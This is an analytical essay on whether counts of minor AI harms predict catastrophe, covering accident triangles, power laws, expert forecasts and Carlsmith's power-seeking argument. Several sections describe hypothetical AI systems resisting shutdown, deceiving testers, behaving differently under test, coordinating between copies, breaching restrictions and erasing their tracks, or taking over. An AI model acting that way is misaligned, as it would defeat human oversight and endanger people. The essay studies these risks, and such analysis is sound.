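Safety managers often estimate the risk of a disaster by counting minor accidents, because disasters are too rare to study directly. This method has a mixed record even in mines and refineries, where engineers have used it for decades. If it worked for AI, we could estimate the risk of global catastrophe from the growing number of frauds and accidents, without knowing how an agent might take power.

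### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. He had worked with around 1,500 organisations, according to the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*. Safety courses still present his 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

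Many companies concluded from the triangle that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in proportion. That follows only if accidents of different severity have the same causes. If 300 people in a warehouse slip on wet floors for every worker crushed to death by a forklift, keeping the floors dry would prevent the slips but not the deaths. Heinrich was writing about similar accidents, so the companies' conclusion goes further than his claim.

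Nobody can confirm or refute Heinrich's ratio of minor to severe accidents because his records of some 50,000 incidents are unavailable, as Yorio and Moore (2018) explain in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*. They also report that researchers disagree about whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes, and that a study of healthcare found no fixed ratio. Marriott disagrees with Heinrich most strongly in *Triangular Fallacy*, where he sees few if any causal links between minor and major accidents and thinks that work on the minor ones distracts people from the worst dangers.

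*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tested Heinrich's triangle on 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012. Mines that had more nonfatal incidents in one year had a higher chance of a fatal accident in the next. Each extra near miss was associated with an 8% higher chance, and each extra permanently disabling injury with a chance 6.63 times as high.

Much of this was due to size, since mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. After the researchers adjusted for hours worked, an extra near miss raised the chance of a fatal accident by only 2% and an extra disabling injury by 37%. Less serious injuries no longer had a clear effect. The adjustment may hide part of a real link, so the researchers treat the unadjusted and adjusted figures as upper and lower limits. Even the lower limit gives Heinrich some support, and Marriott's position looks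 too strong for mines.

The causes differed a great deal with severity, however:

| Cause | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 29% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Handling materials | Not in the top ten | 46% | Not in the top ten |
| Roof falls | 9% | 2% | 73% |
| Dust explosions | 9% | Not in the top ten | 4% |

A manager who worked only on the most common near miss would have put nearly all the effort into preventing roof falls, although haulage killed three times as many miners. Roof falls dominate the near misses partly because American mines must report an unplanned roof fall even when it hurts nobody. Counts of AI incidents also depend on which incidents get investigated or reported. A bank has to investigate a missing million, but nobody has to report a chatbot's bad advice if it causes no harm.

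The mining study can't show whether minor accidents predict disasters, because Moore and colleagues recorded only whether a mine had a fatal accident in a given year. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, counted the same as an accident that killed one. This kept a single disaster from distorting the results, but it also left out the difference between one death and many, which matters most for a global catastrophe.

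The closest equivalent of a mine is probably an AI developer. A company whose systems often fail in small ways may well be more likely to have a serious failure, and its record could help regulators decide which companies to inspect. Counting frauds by unconnected criminals around the world is much less like what Moore and colleagues did.

### Injury rates before the Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to review safety at all five of its American refineries. The panel was not asked to find the cause of the explosion.

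The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety is about slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety is about leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other faults that can release dangerous materials or cause an explosion. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved significantly. The company took this as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and the panel concluded that this gave it "a false sense of confidence".

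There were better warnings of the explosion than the injury rate. The Texas City refinery had already had two other fatal incidents in 2004. The panel also found that BP's refineries did not always comply on time with the company's own standards, including those for inspecting equipment, maintaining critical alarms and investigating near misses. An overdue inspection hurts nobody, so injury rates don't include it, but it is directly connected to how refineries explode. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called on BP's executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety.

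The panel also warned that a long time without a process accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and that it can make people complacent.

Cloned-voice fraud is the AI counterpart of the slips and falls. An increase or decrease in such fraud is weak evidence about the danger from autonomous agents, just as BP's falling injury rate was weak evidence about the risk of explosions. The equivalent of an overdue inspection would be a developer that stops monitoring its agents, or an agent that gets past a restriction without doing any damage, and neither would add to a total of deaths or financial losses.

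### Power laws

Heinrich's ratio ends at a major injury. To extend the reasoning to thousands or millions of deaths, statisticians often use a *power law*, a formula for how much rarer events become as they become larger:

*P(X > x) = (x/x₀)^(−a)*

*X* is the size of an event, such as its death toll, and *x₀* is the smallest size that counts. *P(X > x)* is the share of events of at least size *x₀* that are larger than *x*. The tail exponent, *a*, determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Events ten times as large are a tenth as common with an exponent of 1, and about a third as common with an exponent of 0.5.

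In the mining study, for example, one of the 668 fatal events killed 29 people and none killed more, which implies an exponent of roughly 1.9. At that rate, an accident with ten times as many deaths would be about 80 times rarer. A single disaster is far too little evidence to establish the exponent, but the calculation shows how weakly the frequency of single-death accidents predicts enormous disasters when the exponent is large.

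Under a power law, going from 50 deaths to 500 reduces the frequency of events by the same factor as going from 50 million to 500 million. This makes it possible to extrapolate from small events to large ones, but real processes often have a maximum size, as car crashes and thefts do. Records of small events may fit a power law very well and show no sign of that maximum. They may also miss a separate cause that produces only very large events, such as a takeover by an agent.

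### What forecasters expect by 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked about both moderate and enormous harms, so we can check whether people's forecasts of enormous harms look extrapolated from their forecasts of moderate ones.

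The moderate harm was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts and superforecasters gave it an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fewer mentioned military systems, and fewer still mentioned transport accidents or people who deliberately use AI as a weapon.

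The enormous harm was a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. For this question, the experts had to assume either that AI in 2030 was still only a capable assistant (slow progress) or that it could match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks (rapid progress).

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
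|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute did not fit a power law to these answers, but they are enough to work out which exponent would connect them. If harmful events occur independently and at a steady rate, a 62% chance of at least one by 2050 means an average of 0.968 events. A 1% chance means an average of 0.01005 events, and a 5% chance means 0.0513. Ten per cent of humanity is about 820 million people, which is 16.4 million times as many as 50. With slow progress, the exponent is:

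*a = ln(0.968 ÷ 0.01005) ÷ ln(16.4 million) ≈ 0.27*

With rapid progress it is about 0.18. Using the probabilities directly, without converting them into average numbers of events, gives a similar range of 0.15 to 0.25. These are very small exponents, as a comparison with larger ones shows:

| Tail exponent | How common events are when ten times as large | Chance by 2050 of an event that kills 820 million |
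|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | About two-thirds as common | 5% |
| 0.27 | Just over half as common | 1% |
| 0.5 | About a third as common | 0.02% |
| 1 | A tenth as common | 0.000006% |

Extrapolation alone, with an exponent of 0.5, puts the risk of catastrophe at about 0.02%. The experts' figures are 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, which are 50 and 250 times as high. The experts seem to expect about one event with at least 50 deaths by 2050, but extrapolation would require about 40 such events to reach 1% and about 200 to reach 5%.

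They therefore appear to worry for reasons other than the frequency of smaller harms, and their written explanations fit this reading. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would raise the risk because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe could reach the 10% threshold before smaller disasters frightened governments into acting. If it couldn't, extrapolation would fail for another reason, since a moderate disaster would make an enormous one less likely.

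The arguments in an earlier tournament were similar. According to Hadshar, who summarised them with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants argued mainly about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it had a plausible way to kill so many people. They also argued about whether AI would have an incentive to do so, whether it would be misaligned and whether people would give it control of critical systems. Sceptics pointed to the logistical difficulty of killing people in remote places, and others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. Extrapolating from accidents or crimes was not among either side's main arguments.

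### How far to trust the calculation

The exponents are approximate because the questions they compare don't match exactly. The 62% includes events that do $100 billion of damage without killing anyone, since either deaths or damage can meet the threshold, as in the Delphi study. If the chance of an event with 50 deaths were only 40%, the exponents would fall to about 0.14 and 0.24, and the forecasts would look even less like an extrapolation.

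The 62% is also not conditional on any particular speed of progress, while the catastrophe forecasts are. If the experts had assumed rapid progress, they would presumably have given the moderate event a higher chance. If that chance were 90%, the exponent for rapid progress would rise from 0.18 to about 0.23, which is still very small. Combining the 1% and the 5% into one forecast would be useful, but it requires a probability that progress will be rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* warns against taking that probability from LEAP's own results. It argues that one widely quoted figure came from a question about how many panel members would later describe progress as rapid, not about the chance of rapid progress.

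The two medians may also come from different people. The catastrophe question can include deaths from many connected events over five years, while the moderate harm is a single event. None of these problems would plausibly raise the exponent from 0.2 to 0.5.

Asking the experts about disasters of intermediate size would be a better test. If a single power law connected their forecasts, they should put the chance that an AI event will kill more than five million people by 2050 at between 4% and 12%. An answer barely above their forecast for a full catastrophe would mean they expect AI disasters to be either fairly small or enormous, with little in between. Someone who believed that accidents are limited in scale but a takeover is not would expect roughly this pattern.

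Changes in forecasts over time also provide a little evidence. In the 2022 tournament, before the launch of ChatGPT, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe with the same 10% threshold at 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. In 2026, after almost four years of deepfakes, frauds and accidents, the median LEAP expert gave figures no higher than these, even when assuming rapid progress. The two panels had different members, and only 30 experts answered in 2022, so this comparison can't show that the harms had no effect on anyone's view. But it doesn't support the idea that experts become more worried about catastrophe as they see more ordinary harm.

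### Forecasts of crime losses

LEAP also asked about crime. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expected them to keep rising:

| Median forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If progress is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

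With rapid progress, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more in 2031. They expected cloned voices, personalised messages and automatic selection of victims to help attackers more than defenders. Even so, $70 billion in 2031 would mean average growth of about 22% a year, a little less than the 27% a year between 2022 and 2025.

With rapid AI progress, the forecast for crime in 2031 is about 50% higher, and the forecast for catastrophe by 2050 is five times as high. The comparison is rough because the years differ. Still, it suggests that the experts don't think of catastrophe as crime on a larger scale, since they would then have no obvious reason to expect AI progress to affect the two so differently. One explanation is that criminals can do most of what they need to with existing AI, while a catastrophe may depend on abilities that don't exist yet.

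Losses of $70 billion in 2031 would be some evidence that AI had progressed quickly, but tests of what AI systems can do would measure that more directly.

### How small harms could add up

People who extrapolate from small harms take them as a sign that a large one will happen later. Some philosophers have suggested that the small harms could themselves become the catastrophe, by weakening the institutions that societies depend on. This argument should be considered separately, because it doesn't depend on a power law and would make ordinary harms important even if Heinrich was entirely wrong.

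In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt disaster, such as a takeover. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total does lasting damage.

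Her argument has four steps. A disturbance begins in one place, as when an error in one AI system corrupts the data that others use. It spreads through connected systems. Failures then make one another worse, and finally the whole system passes a threshold beyond which it can't correct itself. Power grids and financial markets sometimes fail this way, and she argues that economic, political and military institutions are connected closely enough to do the same.

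As an illustration, she imagines the year 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch everyone, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. AI-driven cyberattacks then cut off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

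Kasirzadeh presents the story as a thought experiment, which makes the mechanism easy to understand but isn't evidence that events will unfold this way. Much of the danger in the story exists before the blackout. Mass unemployment and engineered pathogens are larger harms than the frauds and accidents of 2025 and 2026, and the hardest part of the argument is explaining how the world gets from there to the story's conditions in 2040. A continental blackout would also shut down many of the AI systems that were making matters worse.

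She responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that past civilisations were far less connected, and that covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can now disrupt the whole world. Covid-19 is good evidence that harm can spread, but weaker evidence that the harm would be permanent, since trade, travel and schools recovered.

### A polycrisis

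Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related case and explains in more detail how harms could combine. A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately. He assumes that no single government or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. His model then depends on three claims: AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another much worse, and the result is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

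The first claim is easy to accept, because cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and surveillance, which are among the harms he lists, already exist. To support the second, he argues that some harms could leave society less able to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated disasters could use up money and attention, as covid-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people could protect themselves from the damage and so lose interest in preventing it. Disinformation could make it harder to agree on what was wrong.

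Each of these seems possible, though Bales deliberately considers only how things could go badly. Harms can also weaken one another. He notes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack. He does not estimate how likely a polycrisis is, which would require accounting for these effects, and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to investigate.

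The ability to cope with harms matters more than the number of harms. For example, a hospital that can treat 100 patients a day can manage 95 arrivals a day indefinitely. If arrivals rise to 105, the waiting list grows by five every day, even though no patient is sicker than before. If overwork then makes nurses ill, the hospital can treat fewer people and the list grows faster. Someone who counted only arrivals would see a small increase and miss that the hospital could no longer keep up.

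Bales describes three ways a polycrisis could end in existential catastrophe. The first is an extreme and lasting concentration of power. Governments or companies with the best AI might use surveillance and autonomous weapons to stay in control, while disinformation kept anyone from organising against them. LEAP gives a rough idea of how seriously experts take a milder version of this. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

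In the second, people hand over more and more decisions to AI because competitors who do so are faster and cheaper. The systems might pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare. No system would need to seize anything, and no company could safely stop using AI while its rivals continued. Krook expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy of this general kind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique that discusses Krook's work, observes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is hard to reconcile with stories in which the economy and the power supply are failing at the same time.

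The third is a takeover by AI agents, which a polycrisis could make easier. A weakened society might not notice the attempt or agree on a response, and the agents might already control much of what they needed. Bales argues only that a takeover could succeed after a polycrisis when it would otherwise have failed, and he doesn't regard this as an independent argument that agents would want power.

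### Catastrophe without an agent that seeks power

Of these routes, only a takeover requires an AI system with aims of its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls risks such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power "systemic" because they can arise even if every individual system behaves as it should. People could also cause a catastrophe using an AI that cannot plan for itself, by doing the planning themselves. A security service could decide whom to spy on, which rivals to discredit and when to act, and use AI only to carry out those decisions. If the service gained permanent control of the world this way, the catastrophe would be existential even though people had chosen the goal.

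Someone convinced by Kasirzadeh or Bales has a reason to think that fraud and disinformation could contribute to a catastrophe, but no new reason to think that agents will resist being switched off. Adding the accumulative risk to the risk of a takeover gives a higher total, but it would be a mistake to present that total as the risk from autonomous agents.

It also means LEAP's forecasts may leave out part of the accumulative risk, such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship that killed less than 10% of humanity.

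### What would show that harms are accumulating

A rising number of frauds would not be enough. It would support Bales's first claim, which hardly anyone disputes, and it would be almost equally likely in a world where institutions were coping. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States still amount to less than a thousandth of the country's annual output. The later steps need different evidence:

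| What the argument needs | An observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| One kind of harm makes another worse | After a wave of deepfakes, people ignore genuine warnings in an emergency |
| Institutions lose the ability to recover | Hospitals or power companies take longer to recover from similar attacks each year |
| Failures spread between sectors | An error in one widely used AI system disrupts banks, transport and hospitals together |
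| People can't reverse the change | A government tries to take a task back from AI and finds that nobody can do it any more |

Some of these observations would be striking even if nobody died. If instead hospitals recovered faster from each attack, or banks got back a growing share of stolen money, people who fear that small harms will accumulate into a global one should worry less. The FBI's figures can't yet settle this, because they show that losses have grown but not whether institutions are getting worse at dealing with each fraud.

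Such evidence may be hard to collect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that damage from everyday use of AI could build up through repetition and feedback without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. That would explain why the damage doesn't appear in incident databases. But a claim of harm without visible incidents is also difficult to test, so people who make it need to say in advance which long-term measurements would prove them wrong.

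Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could develop ways to monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Yet she leaves open where the thresholds lie and which early signs would show that society was approaching one. Until researchers can answer those questions, they can't tell from a count of ordinary harms whether a collapse is close.

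## The argument for catastrophe from autonomous agents, and what ordinary harms add to it

People who expect autonomous agents to cause a catastrophe argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal would have good reason to take power from people, and that developers are likely to build such agents. They seldom base this argument on the number of accidents or crimes. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the argument into six premises, so we can ask which of them a crash or a fraud would make more likely.

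### The six premises

Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, focuses on what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or military strategy. They make plans to achieve objectives and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, makes plans but is not strategically aware, since it models only the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also lack this awareness.

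Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power against their designers' wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
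| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all of them are true:

*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%*

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Both totals predate ChatGPT. He never put much weight on the exact numbers, and when he tried low and high estimates for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also worried that he discussed the subject mostly with people who already thought it important.

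Multiplying a chain of probabilities can make a risk look too small. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one, and they hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. But an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and again got about 5%.

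His figure for premise 3, the difficulty of building safe systems, is low because a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and people can control some of those, for instance by keeping it off the internet. He thinks it would be very hard to build an APS system that would avoid seeking power in every possible situation, but he is much less sure how hard it would be to build one that avoids it in the situations it meets.

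Carlsmith worries that people would release systems that might seek power because those systems are also extremely useful, though he agrees that nobody would want one that was dangerous and useless. He imagines that scientists create chimpanzees smarter than humans, which design vaccines and win elections for people in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees would seize power if that got them more food. Even so, when a pandemic came, somebody would give them more freedom in exchange for a vaccine, and people who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it.

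The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that harm on this scale would not happen, partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and provoke a response. He thought it more likely than not that people would keep control even after such damage.

### Why power would be useful to an agent

The case for premises 3 and 4 depends on instrumental convergence. Carlsmith applies the thesis to APS systems that plan in pursuit of a flawed objective. He thinks we should expect such systems to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. He takes five examples of useful means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: continued existence, protection of one's current goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Protecting its current goals is useful to an agent because it would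 probably fail to achieve them if it let people rewrite them.

In a simple demonstration, OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in a room with blocks. The seekers learned to climb in with a ramp, so the hiders began locking the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Neither team was rewarded for controlling objects, but both learned to do it because it helped them hide or seek. This is only weak evidence about APS systems, since the designers had not tried to discourage the behaviour and it is unclear how much the agents were planning.

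A system can be misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but the engineers can still switch the system off. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its planning, or resisted attempts to remove it.

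One objection is that humans are intelligent planners, yet most of them don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith replies that most humans could not succeed and would lose a lot by trying. Few people set out to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. For an agent far more capable than its rivals, power might often be as easy to get as the cheque. He accepts that people also hold back for ethical reasons, and that training might give AI systems a similar restraint. He regards instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

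### What ordinary harms lack

Carlsmith contrasts power-seeking agents with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. An agent that wanted power would study people's countermeasures and change its plans. Even simulated organisms that cannot plan can evade a test. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop such organisms from replicating too fast by measuring each mutant in a separate test environment and deleting the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When Ofria made the test harder to recognise, they evolved to replicate quickly only some of the time, so some of them escaped deletion.

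An agent that knew it was being tested could deliberately deceive the testers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence can support, lists a related precondition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in a lecture in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour. He also described how an agent could resist a government's attempt to shut it down by recruiting human allies and making it unclear to the public whether the AI, a company or the government itself was to blame (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

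Crime is a closer comparison to catastrophe from autonomous agents than a car crash is, because fraudsters also adapt. Carlsmith suggests that computer security may be the closest comparison. But if police arrest a gang of fraudsters, the gang's voice-cloning software will not continue the fraud in pursuit of its own goals, as an autonomous agent might.

Copies of an agent could also fail together. Uber's test cars shared only faults, but copies of an agent would also share goals, and Carlsmith thinks they might coordinate much better than groups of people do. They could turn on people at the same time even without communicating. A misaligned system might behave well for years because any attempt to gain power is too likely to fail. If other systems then caused enough disruption, trying could become worthwhile for every copy at once. But systems from different developers might have different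 goals and oppose one another.

Finally, people may be unable to recover from the first large failure. Planes and rockets became safer because engineers learned from crashes that did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking agent is more like an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads. A laboratory storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone could not improve its safety by trial and error. But he also finds it plausible that people would contain a series of increasingly serious agent failures and respond with recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans. They would have less chance to do this if AI improved very quickly between the small failures and the large ones.

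### How a crash, a fraud and a breach affect the premises

The table covers the crash in Tempe, a deepfake fraud like the one in Singapore, and an agent knowingly disobeying an instruction, as in the earlier example of the forbidden folder.

| Premise | Crash | Fraud | Knowing breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | No more likely | Slightly more likely if agents did most of the work | Slightly more likely if the agent planned its way past an obstacle |
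| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | Slightly less likely if buyers take fright | Slightly more likely, since criminals also want capable agents | Slightly less likely if customers lose trust |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | Almost no effect, because the car was bad at its task | Almost no effect, because the system did what its user wanted | More likely, especially if the fault returns after a fix |
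| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | Slightly more likely, because Uber had weakened its supervision | Almost no effect | More likely if the agent gained access or avoided oversight |
| 5. People lose power permanently | Less likely if investigators quickly find and correct the cause | Less likely if banks recover the money, more likely if the same trick keeps working | Less likely if monitors catch it at once, more likely if nobody notices for months |
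| 6. This is a catastrophe | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The differences in the third row come from Carlsmith's distinction between incompetence and misalignment. An employee who gives a bad presentation is trying to do the job but doing it badly, while one who steals from the company is competently doing something else. Uber's car failed to recognise a pedestrian, which is incompetence. The deepfakes in Singapore worked as the criminals wanted. Only the breach suggests that the system's own aims differed from those of the people in charge.

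Carlsmith says we should be very worried if early incidents involve agents lying to people, breaking out of contained environments, getting access to resources without permission or tampering with their own rewards. He would not count false statements by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a warning about the most serious kinds of power-seeking. An agent may also knowingly break a rule for reasons that have little to do with power. If it opens a forbidden folder to finish its task sooner, it is misaligned in the same way as the electricity system. It is more worrying if the agent then copies a password or deletes the record of what it did.

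Carlsmith's figures also show how much each kind of evidence could matter. Changing one premise changes the total in the same proportion. Anna, the imaginary forecaster, gave a breach a likelihood ratio of 2. If the breach doubles the odds of premise 3 alone, that premise rises from 40% to 57% and the total rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. If a fraud raises premise 2 from 80% to 81%, the total becomes 5.2%. If a successful crash investigation lowers premise 5 from 40% to 38%, the total falls to 4.9%. These changes are only examples, but the multiplication also sets limits that don't depend on them:

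| Premise that becomes certain | Total if the other figures stay the same |
|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 12.8% |
| 4. Some seek power and do great damage | 7.9% |
| 5. People lose power permanently | 12.8% |
| 6. This is a catastrophe | 5.4% |

If fraud showed only that criminals wanted capable agents, it could raise the total to at most 6.4%, however much fraud there was. Evidence that safe agents are hard to build, or that people couldn't recover from a large failure, could more than double the total.

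The largest change since 2021 has come from AI's abilities rather than its harms. Agents now break into companies with little human help, and Carlsmith counted hacking among the tasks that give real power. His 35% chance that APS systems would still be infeasible in 2070 looks much too high, and developers' spending on agents leaves little doubt about the incentives to build them. If premises 1 and 2 were certain, his other figures would give a total of 9.9%, even without evidence from accidents or crime. Faster progress could raise the total further, since he had allowed for up to 50 years of research on making such systems safe.

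### Whether agents would seek that much power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but denies that this gives us reason to expect a takeover. He separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some means, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means.
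- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Power might likewise be useful to an AI system with several goals, but its other goals might keep it from disempowering humanity to get it. This could be true even of a misaligned system, since a system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. Thorstad asks for evidence that systems will be misaligned badly enough to disempower humanity.

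The usual evidence comes from systems that pursue the wrong goal because of how people trained them. One simulated agent lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, which gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad replies that the real examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand much more about what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up such research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

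He also examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021, which some people take as mathematical support for the fear of power-seeking. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation *s* as the agent's average ability to get what it might want from there:

*power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]*

*R(s)* is the reward the agent gets in the situation, and *V\*(s)* is the total reward it can get by acting as well as possible from then on. *γ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each later step compared with the one before. The average is over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues proved that situations with more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards, and that keeping options open therefore tends to be the best choice.

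Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states, and it is shut down in one and still running in the other three. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares only about where it ends up would prefer to keep running, which is the sense in which "most" goals favour avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad's first objection is that staying switched on isn't the same as taking power from humanity. Even an agent that wanted to save whales would benefit from having more options. He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states where the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland has 12 states and three others remain, the best reward falls in Dreamland in 80% of the ways of arranging the rewards. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count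 sheep for ever. Either we could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do. He also points out that training doesn't assign goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make it likely that someone with a decent upbringing will rob her.

These objections show that the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a takeover, but they weaken Carlsmith's argument less. Premise 4 requires only that *some* of the systems in use seek power, whereas Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. Premise 5 is about their combined effect, so no single system has to aim at ruling the world. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a misaligned system that understood people would know what they wanted to hear. Moral understanding also doesn't always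 stop a system from doing harm, as the dating-app fraud showed.

Thorstad has still identified the largest gap in the argument. A knowing breach is some evidence that an agent will put its task above a restriction, but it doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice for the task. Similarly, someone who parks illegally to save time might never rob a bank. A reader persuaded by Thorstad to halve the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 would cut Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to 1.3%.

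### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect society to manage the dangers of AI much as it has managed those of other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

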